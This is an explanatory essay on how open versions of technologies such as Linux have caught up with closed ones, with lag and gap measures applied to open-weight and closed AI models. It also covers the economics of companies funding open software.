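# How open versions of a technology have caught up with closed ones, and what that history says about frontier AI

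## What "open", "closed" and "caught up" mean

Supporters of openly released AI models often compare them with Linux, the free operating system that overtook commercial versions of Unix on servers. They expect open models to overtake closed ones in the same way, as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted in a 2024 letter.

An operating system is the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, developed Unix at the end of the 1960s, and by the 1980s several computer makers were selling their own versions. Linux, which the Finnish student Linus Torvalds started in 1991, did much the same work and cost nothing. According to *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), Linux runs most of the world's computers, including web servers and, through Android, most phones.

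Other technologies have had comparable races. For decades governments knew the most about codes and ciphers, until academic researchers independently worked out much of that knowledge and published it. Chip makers have copied, licensed and worked around each other's designs since the 1970s. Whether these cases are relevant to AI depends on exactly what outsiders obtained and what "caught up" means, and the Linux comparison leaves both vague.

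### What outsiders could get

A version of a technology is closed if its working details are secret or legally reserved to its owner. It is open if outsiders may obtain, use and build on it. This definition of "open" is loose because what outsiders obtain varies widely from case to case.

Anyone may read the source code of Linux, change it and pass on the result, and software released on these terms is called open source. Source code is the text that programmers write, which a program called a compiler turns into instructions for the machine. A company that sells closed software usually ships only the machine instructions, which customers can run but would have great trouble reading or changing. Nobel and colleagues pick out two practices that depend on the freedom to change and share source code. The first is the pull request, a change that somebody proposes for the main project. For example,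 Intel and AMD, which compete in processors, both maintain the code that makes Linux work well on their chips, and every other user benefits. The second is the fork, a copy that is developed separately. Apple built Darwin, the open core of its closed macOS, from the code of earlier open projects.

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, differs from the other cases because it was knowledge that became open. If a journal article fully describes a cipher, a competent reader can write the program without an accompanying file. The closed version was whatever the intelligence agencies knew and did not publish.

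Chips are harder to classify. A firm can license its processor design to a second source, a manufacturer with permission to make the same chip so that buyers have two suppliers. Only firms that sign such a contract get the design. An open specification is available to everyone but includes less. RISC-V, for example, is a free instruction set, the list of commands that a processor must be able to carry out, and any firm may design a chip around it. That firm may keep its own design secret, and the specification doesn't explain how to manufacture the chip. AMD's processors run the same programs as Intel's, but AMD guards its designs much as Intel does. Its processors are therefore a rival closed version, which makes them good evidence about how fast one company can match another but not about openness.

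For AI models, the open part is usually the weights. A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple calculating units, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. A large model may have a trillion of them. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the correct output. The calculations this requires are called the model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the data, specialist labour and computing power for developing a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

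A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights. Someone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. A customer of a closed model sends questions to the developer's computers and gets answers back. Hardware has become more important because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from extra training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A person with the weights and one modest machine therefore gets less out of the model than a company with a data centre.

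Weights are closer to a compiled program than to source code. Nobel and colleagues describe them as a lossy compression of the training data, from which nobody can recover the original. They give the example of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Outsiders could fine-tune Llama 2, but they could not have turned it into Llama 3, because that would have required the training data and the freedom to change the network's architecture. On this view, open weights do not allow true forks. They also do not allow pull requests, because a contributor cannot predict well enough what changing the weights will do.

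The argument is convincing about the descendants of a single model. It is weaker as a forecast about open models in general, because a company can train its own model and release the weights. The strong open models on Epoch AI's list come from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and a few other companies that did this. This differs from how people built Linux, because one company matches another and then gives the result away.

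In a statement from Paris in May, G7 digital ministers proposed four labels for AI releases (G7, 2026). "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the weights, the code for running the model, the training code and the full training data, all under an open source licence. "Open Source AI" lets the developer withhold data that it cannot legally or technically share, provided it describes the data in detail. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code for running them. "Weights Available AI" covers releases with restrictions on use, such as Llama 3.2, whose licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The OECD's *AI openness* points out that a developer may also publish the code that runs a model but withhold the weights, or publish the weights with little documentation.

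Few open releases meet the stricter standards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI asks for. That omission would rule them out of both of the G7's upper labels. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. People ordinarily use "open weights" for any model whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence.

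### Lag and gap

"Caught up" can refer to a length of time or to a difference in quality. Let F(t) be the best score that any closed version has reached by date t, and O(t) the best score that any open version has reached by then. The lag is the time since the closed side first had what the open side has now:

L(t) = t − (the earliest date s at which F(s) ≥ O(t))

The gap is the difference in score on the same date:

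G(t) = F(t) − O(t)

On a graph with time on the horizontal axis, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the gap is the vertical distance. If there is no such date s up to time t, the open version is ahead.

Economists have long applied the horizontal measure to countries. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) calls it time distance. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) takes a country's use of a technology in a given year and counts how many years earlier the United States last used it as intensively. Uruguay's electricity production per head in 1990 matched the American level of 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per head in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

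Comin and colleagues say they use lags partly because lags do not depend on units. Changing the scoring scale in any way that keeps the scores in the same order leaves F(s) ≥ O(t) true for exactly the same dates, so every lag stays the same, but the gaps can change. We can therefore compare the lag of an operating system with that of a cipher or a chip, while comparing their gaps would be meaningless.

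What connects the two measures is the speed of the frontier, the best capability that anyone has reached. Suppose that the open version repeats the closed version's path L years later, so that O(t) = F(t − L). If the frontier climbs by a steady r points a year, then F(t) = F(0) + rt, and subtraction gives

G = F(t) − F(t − L) = rL

A frontier that gains 10 points a year and a lag of 18 months make a gap of 15 points, for as long as both hold. If instead the frontier doubles every d years, then F(t) = F(0) × 2^(t/d). The difference in points now keeps growing, but the ratio is fixed:

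F/O = 2^(L/d)

Mozilla's analysis gives a real example. It compares AI models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models lag 4.4 months behind closed ones, and the task length at the closed frontier doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). This ratio stays the same only if the lag does, and in Mozilla's fit the task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If that continued, both the lag and the ratio would shrink.

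This example uses invented numbers to show how much the gap in scores depends on the frontier. An open version always trails the closed one by exactly 12 months. In year 1, the closed version scores 32 and the open one scores 16. Each cell gives the closed score, the open score and the gap.

| Year | Frontier accelerates | Frontier grows steadily | Frontier levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, 16, gap 16 | 32, 16, gap 16 | 32, 16, gap 16 |
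| 2 | 64, 32, gap 32 | 48, 32, gap 16 | 40, 32, gap 8 |
| 3 | 128, 64, gap 64 | 64, 48, gap 16 | 44, 40, gap 4 |
| 4 | 256, 128, gap 128 | 80, 64, gap 16 | 46, 44, gap 2 |

With an accelerating frontier, the closed score doubles every year, and so does the gap. With steady growth of 16 points a year, the gap stays at 16. When each year's gain is half the last one, the gap also halves each year and heads for zero. The open version is 12 months behind in all three columns, so its developers did equally well in each. Convergence, meaning a gap that shrinks towards zero, happens only in the last column, because the closed version improves less each year. The newsletter Interconnects describes something like the other two columns when it says that open AI models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

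Whether the gap grows in that example also depends on the scale. If we count doublings instead of points, the accelerating column rises steadily, and the open version is always one doubling behind. The right description depends on how useful the extra capability is. The gap is growing if a model that handles tasks twice as long is twice as useful, but it is constant if each doubling adds about the same value as the one before.

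Levelling off may also reflect a ceiling in the test rather than in the technology. The industry analysts RedMonk (2026) compared open and closed models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that practically every current model can solve. They call such tests saturated, because they can no longer rank models, and include them only as a record of how open models caught up. The gap on GSM8K has almost disappeared, but this does not show how the same models compare on harder problems.

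A lag measured in years can shrink while other differences widen. Ireland's income per head was 56 years behind the American level in 1950 and 13 years behind in 2000. Across 138 countries, Comin and colleagues found that those furthest behind at the start tended to cut their lags the most. Standard studies of the same half-century do not find that poor countries in general grew faster than rich ones. Both findings can be true, because measuring the lag means comparing Ireland after 1950 with the United States after 1894, when the United States was at a similar stage, while standard studies compare countries over the same years.

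Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found a similar split across 25 major technologies and two centuries. Delays in adopting new technologies became more similar between poor and rich countries, but the difference in how intensively they used those technologies grew. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), models this with one common curve that shifts sideways for later arrival and down for less intensive use. These measures are related to the lag and gap defined above, but not the same, and they suggest that a shorter lag need not mean a smaller difference.

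The formula for the lag fails when quality reaches a ceiling. Suppose a closed program reached its final form in 2010 and an open one equalled it in 2011. The gap has been zero since then, but the closed program first had that quality in 2010, so by 2020 the formula gives a lag of ten years between two equal products. A sensible rule is to treat the lag as zero once the gap closes. Epoch AI avoids the problem by using the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than today's best open one. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts back to the earliest closed model with the same score. Because companies release models at intervals, F(t) rises in steps, and the two methods can give lags that differ by the width of a step.

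Because test scores are noisy, Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its results and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required a clearly higher score, its 2026 estimate of the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

A claim that an open version has caught up needs a date and a rule for what counts as matching, and even then it may not hold for long. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Epoch AI's index. The gap reopened that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini. A few weeks later, Nobel and colleagues still thought it plausible that no meaningful gap in capability would remain.

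### Four measuring traps

Histories of Linux tend to measure its success by market share, which is a poor guide to capability because people may choose a product for its price or licence, or because their colleagues already use it. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, had open weights. But on 1 September closed models held the top four places in a leading index of capability. (OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, and are probably price-conscious.) Usage can also understate the capability of open models. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reached production use less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling rather than the models' ability. The lags of Comin and colleagues also measure use, so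 we can apply their arithmetic to capability, but not their numbers.

The lag formula also needs the date on which the closed side first had a capability, and secrecy hides that date. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, secretly worked out public-key encryption several years before academics published it. A historian with only the published record would have concluded that the open side got there first. If the closed version reached some level h years before the public learned of it, a lag calculated from public dates comes out as L − h, which is too short and can even be negative. The open side has no matching error to cancel this out, because a version that nobody outside can obtain is not yet open. AI comparisons have this problem now, since nearly all of them use the public frontier, which counts only released products. Epoch AI lists as one limit of its own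 estimate that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models.

Matching a closed product on one feature also doesn't mean matching it overall. An early free operating system could run the same text editor as a commercial Unix and still be useless on a machine with many processors. AI models are especially uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their capabilities "jagged" because they do well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends on the task. Mozilla reports that Moonshot's open model K3 entered a ranking of website-building code, based on developers' blind votes, in first place, but scored well below Anthropic's closed Fable 5 on a test of professional knowledge work. Averaging many tests helps, but only to the extent that the tests resemble the work. Epoch AI notes that open models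 tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

The choice of cases can also bias estimates of how long open versions take to catch up. Linux is famous because it won. Anyone who looks only at open versions that caught up will get a finite answer, even if most never do. Suppose that out of ten technologies, four had an open version that caught up after five years on average, and six had one that was still behind after twenty. The successes alone suggest five years, but the median for all ten is more than twenty years, by an unknown amount.

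Comin and colleagues had the same problem with the poorest countries. Their American income series starts in 1600, and a few countries in 1950 were poorer than America was in 1600, so the data couldn't show their exact lags. The paper keeps these countries and reports their lags as minimums, with Botswana in 1950 more than 350 years behind. A technology whose open version has never caught up needs the same treatment, with the years elapsed so far as the lower bound.

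## Rebuilding a known system: Unix and Linux

The programmers who wrote Linux knew from the start what they were building, because Unix already existed. Its manuals described how each part should behave, and anyone with Unix programs could use them to check whether a copy worked. This let people who had never met rebuild an operating system piece by piece, but it did not guarantee that the copy would be as fast or as reliable as the original. When people began to compare the two, they found the open version years behind on some capabilities and ahead on others.

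### How outsiders rebuilt Unix

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie started Unix at Bell Labs in 1969. In 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced GNU ("GNU's Not Unix"), a project to write a complete free replacement for Unix. In 1991 Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux, which was only a kernel, the part of an operating system that shares the processor, memory and disks among the other programs. Most people now use the name Linux for this kernel together with many programs from GNU and elsewhere.

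An operating system's interface is everything a user or program needs to know to use it. On Unix it includes the commands people type and the calls programs make to the kernel, for instance to open a file, but not how the system does the work. The manual for "sort", a command that puts lines of text in order, gives the options it accepts and the output it should produce. A programmer who had never seen AT&T's code could write a new "sort" from that description, install it on a working Unix machine in place of the original, and run the scripts that already relied on it. If they gave the same results, the new part was ready to publish. Meanwhile somebody else could be rewriting "awk", a small language for processing text, and the two programmers didn't need to talk to each other because both were following the same manual.

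GNU made this a rule for its contributors. Under GNU's *Compatibility with Other Implementations*, programs should normally be upward compatible with Berkeley Unix, the University of California's branch of Unix, and with the written standards for the C language and Unix. Upward compatible means that whatever worked with the old program still works with the new one. Contributors could add features, but they were supposed to redesign any that were likely to break real programs.

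The written standard for Unix is POSIX, which describes the commands and kernel calls that a Unix-like system should offer. It is still in use, and The Open Group (2024) published the latest edition with the engineers' association IEEE. Such documents never settled everything. The Open Group's table of the commands in its Unix specification shows which of five specifications include each one. The command "awk" is in all five, but The Open Group warns developers not to assume that a command behaves identically everywhere. Where the documents conflicted or left something out, people rebuilding Unix had to run existing programs and see what happened.

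GNU was useful long before it was complete because each part could be swapped in separately. Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995), in *Fuzz Revisited*, list some of the replacements: "gcc" for the compiler "cc", "bash" for the command interpreter "sh", "less" for the text viewer "more", and "bison" for "yacc". They tested GNU programs on Sun and NeXT machines running those companies' closed operating systems. A volunteer project could therefore find users and get bug reports from them before it had finished an operating system.

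By 1991 GNU had most of the parts but no working kernel. Torvalds wrote one, and it was already running GNU's bash and gcc when he announced it that August. He could again use existing programs as tests. If a program that worked on Unix also worked on the new kernel, the kernel was handling its calls correctly. If the program crashed, Torvalds had a good idea of where to look for the problem. Other programmers downloaded the source code, fixed what failed on their own machines and sent him the changes to merge. Linux 1.0 followed in 1994.

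A free system that did the basic work of Unix arrived about 22 years after Unix itself. That gap is a poor measure of how hard the job was, because for the first 14 years there was no organised project to write one.

### Reliability

The earliest systematic comparison measured how well the programs coped with bad input. Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin wrote a program called "fuzz" that produces random characters, and fed its output to more than 80 Unix utilities, the small programs for jobs such as compiling, searching and formatting text. A utility failed if it crashed or stopped responding. In the group's first results, published in 1990, between a quarter and a third of the utilities failed on each system. Its 1995 study tested seven commercial versions of Unix, as well as Linux and the GNU utilities.

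| System | Year of study | Utilities tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIX (best commercial Unix) | 1995 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| NEXTSTEP (worst commercial Unix) | 1995 | 75 | 32 | 43% |
| Linux | 1995 | 55 | 5 | 9% |
| GNU utilities | 1995 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Linux | 2020 | 74 | 9 | 12% |
| macOS | 2020 | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| FreeBSD | 2020 | 78 | 15 | 19% |

The seven commercial systems had an average failure rate of 23%. The free systems came with fewer utilities, but they still did better when Miller and colleagues compared only the utilities that GNU or Linux offered. The margin over IRIX, the best commercial system, was small, though. At IRIX's failure rate, about eight of the 55 Linux utilities would have failed instead of five. The GNU and Linux results are also not independent, since the Linux system tested included many GNU programs.

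Miller and colleagues offer several explanations. A large company has to support more software on more kinds of machine, including old ones. The GNU programmers were skilled and did the work for fun, and many of their users could find and correct bugs themselves because they had the source code. A GNU utility usually had a named author who answered bug reports, while a company offered an anonymous address and might take a year to release a fix.

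The companies' neglect of their basic utilities probably also helped the open version get ahead. In 1990 Miller and colleagues had published the bugs they found, down to the file and line of code, and people downloaded more than 2,000 copies of their tools and bug lists. Five years later, about 40% of those bugs were still in the commercial systems in exactly the same form. The group suspects that no department took responsibility for basic utilities because improving them brought little glory and few sales. By contrast, the group could not crash the network services on any of the three systems where it tried, two commercial and one Linux.

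Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the experiment on Linux, Apple's macOS and FreeBSD, an open descendant of Berkeley Unix. Linux was the most reliable of the three, although its failure rate had risen from 9% to 12%. Much of that rise may come from a harsher test, which used inputs of up to about 100 megabytes, compared with at most 100 kilobytes in the earlier studies. Three of the nine Linux failures occurred only with inputs above the old maximum, and without them the rate would have been 8%.

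The 2020 results are weak evidence about openness itself, because FreeBSD is as open as Linux and did worst, and macOS is partly built from FreeBSD. The study does show that a closed product can miss fixes made to the open code it uses. Apple was still using an old version of flex, a tool for writing compilers, with a bug that flex's developers had already fixed.

The researchers also tested 14 utilities that volunteers had rewritten in Rust, a newer programming language that prevents many memory errors. The volunteers used GNU's programs as their model, just as GNU had used Unix's. Three of the 14 rewrites hung, compared with one of the originals. Two of the three were apparently just very slow, and the researchers estimated that one would have finished after 155 hours. The interface specified what output the programs should produce, but not how to produce it quickly.

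### Speed on servers

Speed was the subject of a noisy dispute in 1999. The closed competitor this time was Microsoft's Windows NT, which was not a Unix but which companies were buying for the same jobs. Mindcraft, a firm that tests computer systems for paying clients, put both operating systems on a Dell server with four processors. According to Mindcraft's *A File and Web Server Comparison* (1999), NT was 2.5 times as fast at serving files, at 286.7 megabits per second against 114.6, and 3.7 times as fast at serving web pages, at 3,771 requests per second against 1,000. Under heavier load the Linux web server collapsed to 68 requests per second. (Linux was faster at serving files under the lightest loads, by 26%.)

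*A look at the Mindcraft report* (Linux Weekly News, 1999) pointed out that Microsoft was Mindcraft's client and made a long list of objections to the test. Mindcraft had used a version of the Linux kernel with known networking faults, although a newer one was available. It had tuned the network cards for NT but not for Linux, and left the Linux file cache at its default settings. The driver for the disk controller was an early version with a known problem on machines with several processors. The article also rejected some complaints from readers. For example, Mindcraft had limited memory to about a gigabyte, but it did so for both systems, so that part of the test was fair.

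Mindcraft complained in turn that it had asked for help on Linux discussion groups and got no useful answers. It also said that Red Hat, which packaged the version of Linux under test, had told it that support covered only installation. Even if the test was unfair, a buyer without a Linux expert might have ended up with a similarly slow machine.

In June the magazine *PC Week* oversaw a rerun in its own laboratory, with engineers from Red Hat and Microsoft tuning their own systems. *NT beats Linux again in performance tests* (Thurrott, 1999) reports that, on four processors, NT served 4,166 web requests per second and Linux 1,842. NT's lead in web serving had fallen from 3.8 times Linux's speed to 2.3 times, but in file serving it fell only from 2.5 to 2.2. Some critics had blamed Apache, the usual web server program on Linux, but Zeus, a faster commercial program, reached its limit at almost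 the same point. Bad configuration had exaggerated the gap in the first test, but most of the gap was real.

The rerun also showed where Linux fell behind. With one processor, NT was about 1.4 times as fast at serving web pages, and the difference grew as processors were added. *Open Benchmark* (Weiner, 1999), Mindcraft's own account of the rerun, reports that going from one to four processors sped up web serving by 124% on NT but only 42% on Linux. When several processors share one kernel, locks keep them from changing the same data at the same time. The Linux kernel of the time used a few locks that each covered a lot of code, so processors spent much of their time waiting for each other. Only one at a time could run the code for TCP, the protocol that carries web traffic. Mindcraft had an obvious interest in vindicating its first report, but Red Hat did not dispute the cause, and Thurrott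 reports that Red Hat promised a fix in the next series of kernels.

A year later the positions had reversed. SPECweb99, a standard test published by the non-profit SPEC, counts how many simultaneous connections a web server can handle at an acceptable speed. Dell tested two machines of the same model, with the same four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. According to SPEC (2000), the machine running Windows 2000, the successor to NT, scored 1,598 in April 2000, and the one running Linux scored 4,200 in June, 2.6 times as much.

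Pitts (2000), in *Second Quarter 2000 SPECweb99 Results*, listed the differences in hardware, mainly in the disks and the disk controller, and asked whether they could explain the scores. They almost certainly could not. A follow-up by Pitts, *SPECweb99 Benchmark clarification*, quoted somebody close to the tests, who said that the Windows machine had hardly used its disks because all the files fitted in memory. The Linux machine also had the harder job, because SPECweb99 uses more files as the number of connections rises, and it had to serve 13.6 gigabytes of files to the Windows machine's 5.2.

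The software explains much more. The Linux machine ran TUX, a new web server written mostly by Ingo Molnar of Red Hat, instead of Apache. An ordinary web server is a separate program that has to call the kernel for every file and every network message. TUX ran inside the kernel and avoided much of that overhead. The result compares Linux plus TUX with Windows plus Microsoft's web server, and a company that ran Apache on Linux would not have seen such speeds. Molnar also considered the design of TUX completely new, so this was no longer a case of rebuilding something known.

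Microsoft recovered within a year. In November 2000, Linux with an improved TUX scored 7,500 on an eight-processor Dell, according to SPEC. SPEC disqualified Microsoft's December entry because its caching software would not be available to customers within the required three months. In April 2001, Windows with that software scored 8,001 on the same Dell model, 7% higher than Linux (SPEC, 2001).

Whether this made Windows faster depended on the size of the machine. In *Re*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Kegel (2001) compared the published scores. With two processors, Linux scored 3,222 and Windows 2,499, on machines from different makers with equally fast processors. Windows gained more from additional processors and overtook Linux somewhere between two and eight. Kegel added that the eight-processor Linux test was five months older than the Windows one and that TUX was still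 improving. In his figures, the Linux score on that machine rose from 6,387 to 7,500 between July and November 2000.

These tests do not show exactly how long Linux lagged behind NT. NT was clearly ahead in April 1999 and may have been for some time, and Linux could have overtaken it at any point between June 1999 and June 2000. Linux's first published win came fourteen months after its first published defeat. SPECweb99 did not measure file serving, where Linux had also been far behind.

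### Tracing a running system

Linux took much longer to match DTrace, a tool that Sun Microsystems built for Solaris, its commercial Unix. If a busy server slowed down every few minutes, an administrator could use DTrace to chart which programs were waiting for the disk and for how long, with little risk of slowing or crashing the machine. DTrace appeared in 2004, and Linux caught up in 2016, according to The Register's *Linux in 2016 catches up to Solaris from 2004* (2016).

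Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix who had used DTrace for years, judged that Linux had caught up with it in October 2016, when the last major piece was added to a test version of Linux 4.9 (Gregg, 2016, *DTrace for Linux 2016*). In 2014, he wrote, the tracing tools built into Linux still could not measure delays at a point of the user's choosing, or count events inside the kernel without first copying out large amounts of data. A separate tool, SystemTap, could do some of this but had problems of its own. Developers added the missing features by extending BPF, a part of the kernel originally meant for filtering network traffic, until it could run small tracing programs safely.

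He meant raw capability. People who used ready-made tracing tools would notice no difference, but writing a new tool on Linux could take ten or more times as much code as with DTrace. Common one-line questions were about as easy to ask as with DTrace, but for unusual ones Linux users were limited to what a few general-purpose tools could do.

Secrecy does not explain the twelve years. In 2005 Sun published DTrace's source code under the CDDL, an open source licence. The CDDL conflicts with the GPL, the Linux kernel's licence, because each requires anyone who passes on the code to keep it under that same licence. Linux developers could read how DTrace worked but could not put the code into their kernel. FreeBSD's licence is more permissive, and its developers did adopt DTrace. If any open version counts, the open side had this capability within about a year.

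Gregg blames the delay on scattered effort and low priority. Developers had started several rival tracing tools for Linux and never united behind one. In 2000, before DTrace existed, IBM had contributed to a tool that could trace a running Linux system, but the tool never became part of the kernel. Companies that found one of these partial solutions good enough had little reason to pay for a better one. Even BPF tracing had no full-time engineers at first, and Gregg spent about 7% of his working hours on it. Once people began working on it seriously, it took about two years.

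### Supercomputers

The best-known statistic about Linux's success is its share of the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest computers published twice a year since 1993. At first, nearly all the machines on the list ran commercial versions of Unix. The first Linux machine, Avalon, joined in June 1998 at number 314, according to Linux Journal's *Linux and Supercomputers* (2018). Los Alamos National Laboratory had built it for $152,000. Around 2000, about 50 of the 500 machines ran Linux.

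Growth was fastest in the next five years. *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run* (Hemsoth, 2013) reports that Linux reached half the list in 2004, and Linux Journal puts its share at nearly 80% in 2005. These early figures are a little uncertain because the list did not yet break machines down by operating system, as LinuxInsider noted at the time. By 2013 the share was about 95%. The last two exceptions, Chinese machines running IBM's AIX, dropped off the list in November 2017, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China and Linux Dominate Supercomputing*. Linux was still the only operating system on the list in 2022, according to *Hyperion Study Tracks Rise and Impact of Linux Supercomputers* (2022).

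All of this measures adoption. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations, which depends mostly on hardware, and nobody ran the same machines with both Linux and a commercial Unix to see which was better. Hemsoth, drawing on an analysis by the Linux Foundation, the industry group that supports Linux, gives two main reasons for the switch. The first is price, since vendors of closed systems commonly charged for every node (each separate computer within the machine), while Linux without a support contract cost the same for one node or a thousand. The second is the freedom to change the code, since many of the fastest machines had unusual hardware for specialised work, and it was unrealistic to expect a software company to write a custom operating system for each of them.

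The machines were also changing. Avalon was a cluster, a set of ordinary computers joined by a network. In *Linux systems now comprise more than half of world's fastest 500 computers*, Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, said that clusters had grown from a few to more than half the list in three or four years. A cluster runs a separate copy of the operating system on each of its computers. That suited Linux, which in 1999 had performed respectably on one processor but poorly on four. Linux also improved on large machines, but it won partly because buyers moved to a design in which its main weakness mattered less.

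### The lag for each capability

| Capability | Closed version | Open version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Unix-like system | 1969, start of Unix | 1991, first Linux kernel | About 22 years, 14 of them before GNU began |
| Utilities that survive random input | No commercial system as reliable by 1995 | Ahead in the first comparison, 1995 | None |
| Fast web serving on four processors | April 1999 or earlier | Between June 1999 and June 2000 | Probably about a year, possibly more |
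| Safe, programmable tracing | 2004, DTrace in Solaris | 2016 in Linux (Sun opened DTrace itself in 2005) | 12 years for Linux, about 1 for any open version |
| Majority of the TOP500 (adoption) | 1993 or earlier | About 2004 | At least 11 years |

The lags vary too widely for a single figure to represent how long Linux took to catch up, and the hardest problems did not have the longest lags. Each lag consists of the wait before anyone made the work a priority and the time the work took, and the wait varied more. GNU and Torvalds took eight years to produce a basic system after a 14-year wait. Tracing took two years of steady effort after a decade of scattered attempts. Red Hat and the kernel developers began work on web serving almost immediately, because a public defeat had shown them exactly what was wrong and they had strong reasons to fix it.

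The behaviour of closed vendors also mattered. Commercial Unix vendors left known bugs in their utilities for five years, and volunteers easily overtook them. Microsoft responded within a year to its defeat in web serving and retook the lead on large machines. A documented interface showed outsiders what to build and let them divide up the work, but it did not ensure that anyone would do it or prevent the original from improving. Employees of companies such as Red Hat and IBM did the work on large parts of Linux.

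## Why companies pay for open versions

Red Hat, IBM and many other companies pay programmers to improve Linux, even though their competitors get the improvements for free. This makes business sense in two situations. In the first, several companies need the same thing but none of them can win customers with it, so they save money by building it together. In the second, a company wants another product to be cheap because that helps sell its own. Economists call such products complements, and servers and operating systems are an example because a buyer needs both.

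### Sharing the cost

Suppose ten server makers each spend $100 million a year on a private version of Unix. The ten versions are about equally good, so nobody sells more servers because of them. A shared system would cost $150 million a year, more than any private one because it has to run on ten companies' machines. Each maker would also spend $10 million a year fitting it to its own hardware. If all ten split the shared cost equally, each spends $25 million in total, and the industry's bill falls from $1 billion to $250 million.

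Because the shared system is open, a maker could use it without paying for it. This table shows what the others would then spend.

| Makers paying for the shared system | Yearly cost to each payer | Saving compared with a private Unix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $25 million | $75 million |
| 5 | $40 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $85 million | $15 million |
| 1 | $160 million | None (costs $60 million more) |

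No maker would fund the system alone, but two would fund it together, even if the other eight contributed nothing. The eight would do better still, spending only $10 million each, but that gives the two no reason to go back to private systems. A maker would, however, keep its Unix private if doing so won enough customers to earn it more than $75 million a year in extra profit.

IBM described its work on Linux similarly. ITPro's *Corporate investment the price of Linux's freedom* quotes IBM's John Sarsgard, who said in 2003 that the company had 250 engineers working on Linux and was getting a cheaper operating system than it could build itself. IBM could not have built anything comparable with only 250 people. By the mid-2000s it was reportedly contributing about $100 million a year to Linux and other open projects, according to Communications of the ACM's *IBM's Pragmatic Embrace of Open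 Source*. That was roughly a tenth of the estimated total commercial investment in Linux, which exceeded $1 billion a year.

Companies also pay for most of the work on the Linux kernel. *Linux Grows Up and Gets a Job* (2008) reports that paid developers did over 70% of the work and known volunteers 14%, and calls Linux an "economic joint venture" of companies, like the card network Visa. The volunteers' share fell to 11.8% in 2014 and 7.7% in 2016, according to the Linux Foundation. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) attributes 3.9% of the 14,344 changes in version 6.19, released in February 2026, to unpaid developers. Another 9.8% came from people whose employer, if any, Corbet could not identify, so the volunteers' share may be higher. The rest came from consultants and from employees of more than 200 organisations. Intel contributed the most, with 11.1%, and its competitor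 AMD contributed 4.3%.

### Making a complement cheap

A company can have a reason to pay for an open version even if nobody shares the cost. Say a server maker sells 100,000 servers a year at $8,000 each and earns $1,000 on each, and its customers pay a software company another $2,000 per server for the operating system. A free operating system would cut the customer's total from $10,000 to $8,000. If that brought in 20% more customers, the maker would earn an extra $20 million a year, so it would profit from funding the free system as long as doing so cost less than that.

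IBM had this motive too, and it had already had a bad experience depending on another company's operating system. It had licensed the one for its personal computers from Microsoft, which then supplied IBM's competitors as well. IBM later spent half a billion dollars on an alternative, OS/2, that failed. Wladawsky-Berger (2010), who ran IBM's Linux strategy, recalls that two studies recommended adopting Linux across the whole product line, and that IBM announced in January 2000 that it would do so. That December its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, said IBM would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001 (Wilcox, 2000).

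Most of this was not a donation. Computerworld's *Will IBM Linux budget partially eclipse Sun* reports that IBM had no interest in publishing its own packaged version of Linux. *Ok, Who Got the Billion Dollars?* (Webster, 2005) relays a complaint that little of the money had reached the outside projects IBM relied on, such as the Apache web server. That is roughly what one would expect from a company paying for a complement. IBM made money from Linux by selling computers and services whose total cost was lower with a free operating system, and closed programs that ran on top of it. Closed software still brought in about a quarter of IBM's revenue, according to Communications of the ACM. IBM later promised a second $1 billion to adapt Linux to its own Power servers, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux*.

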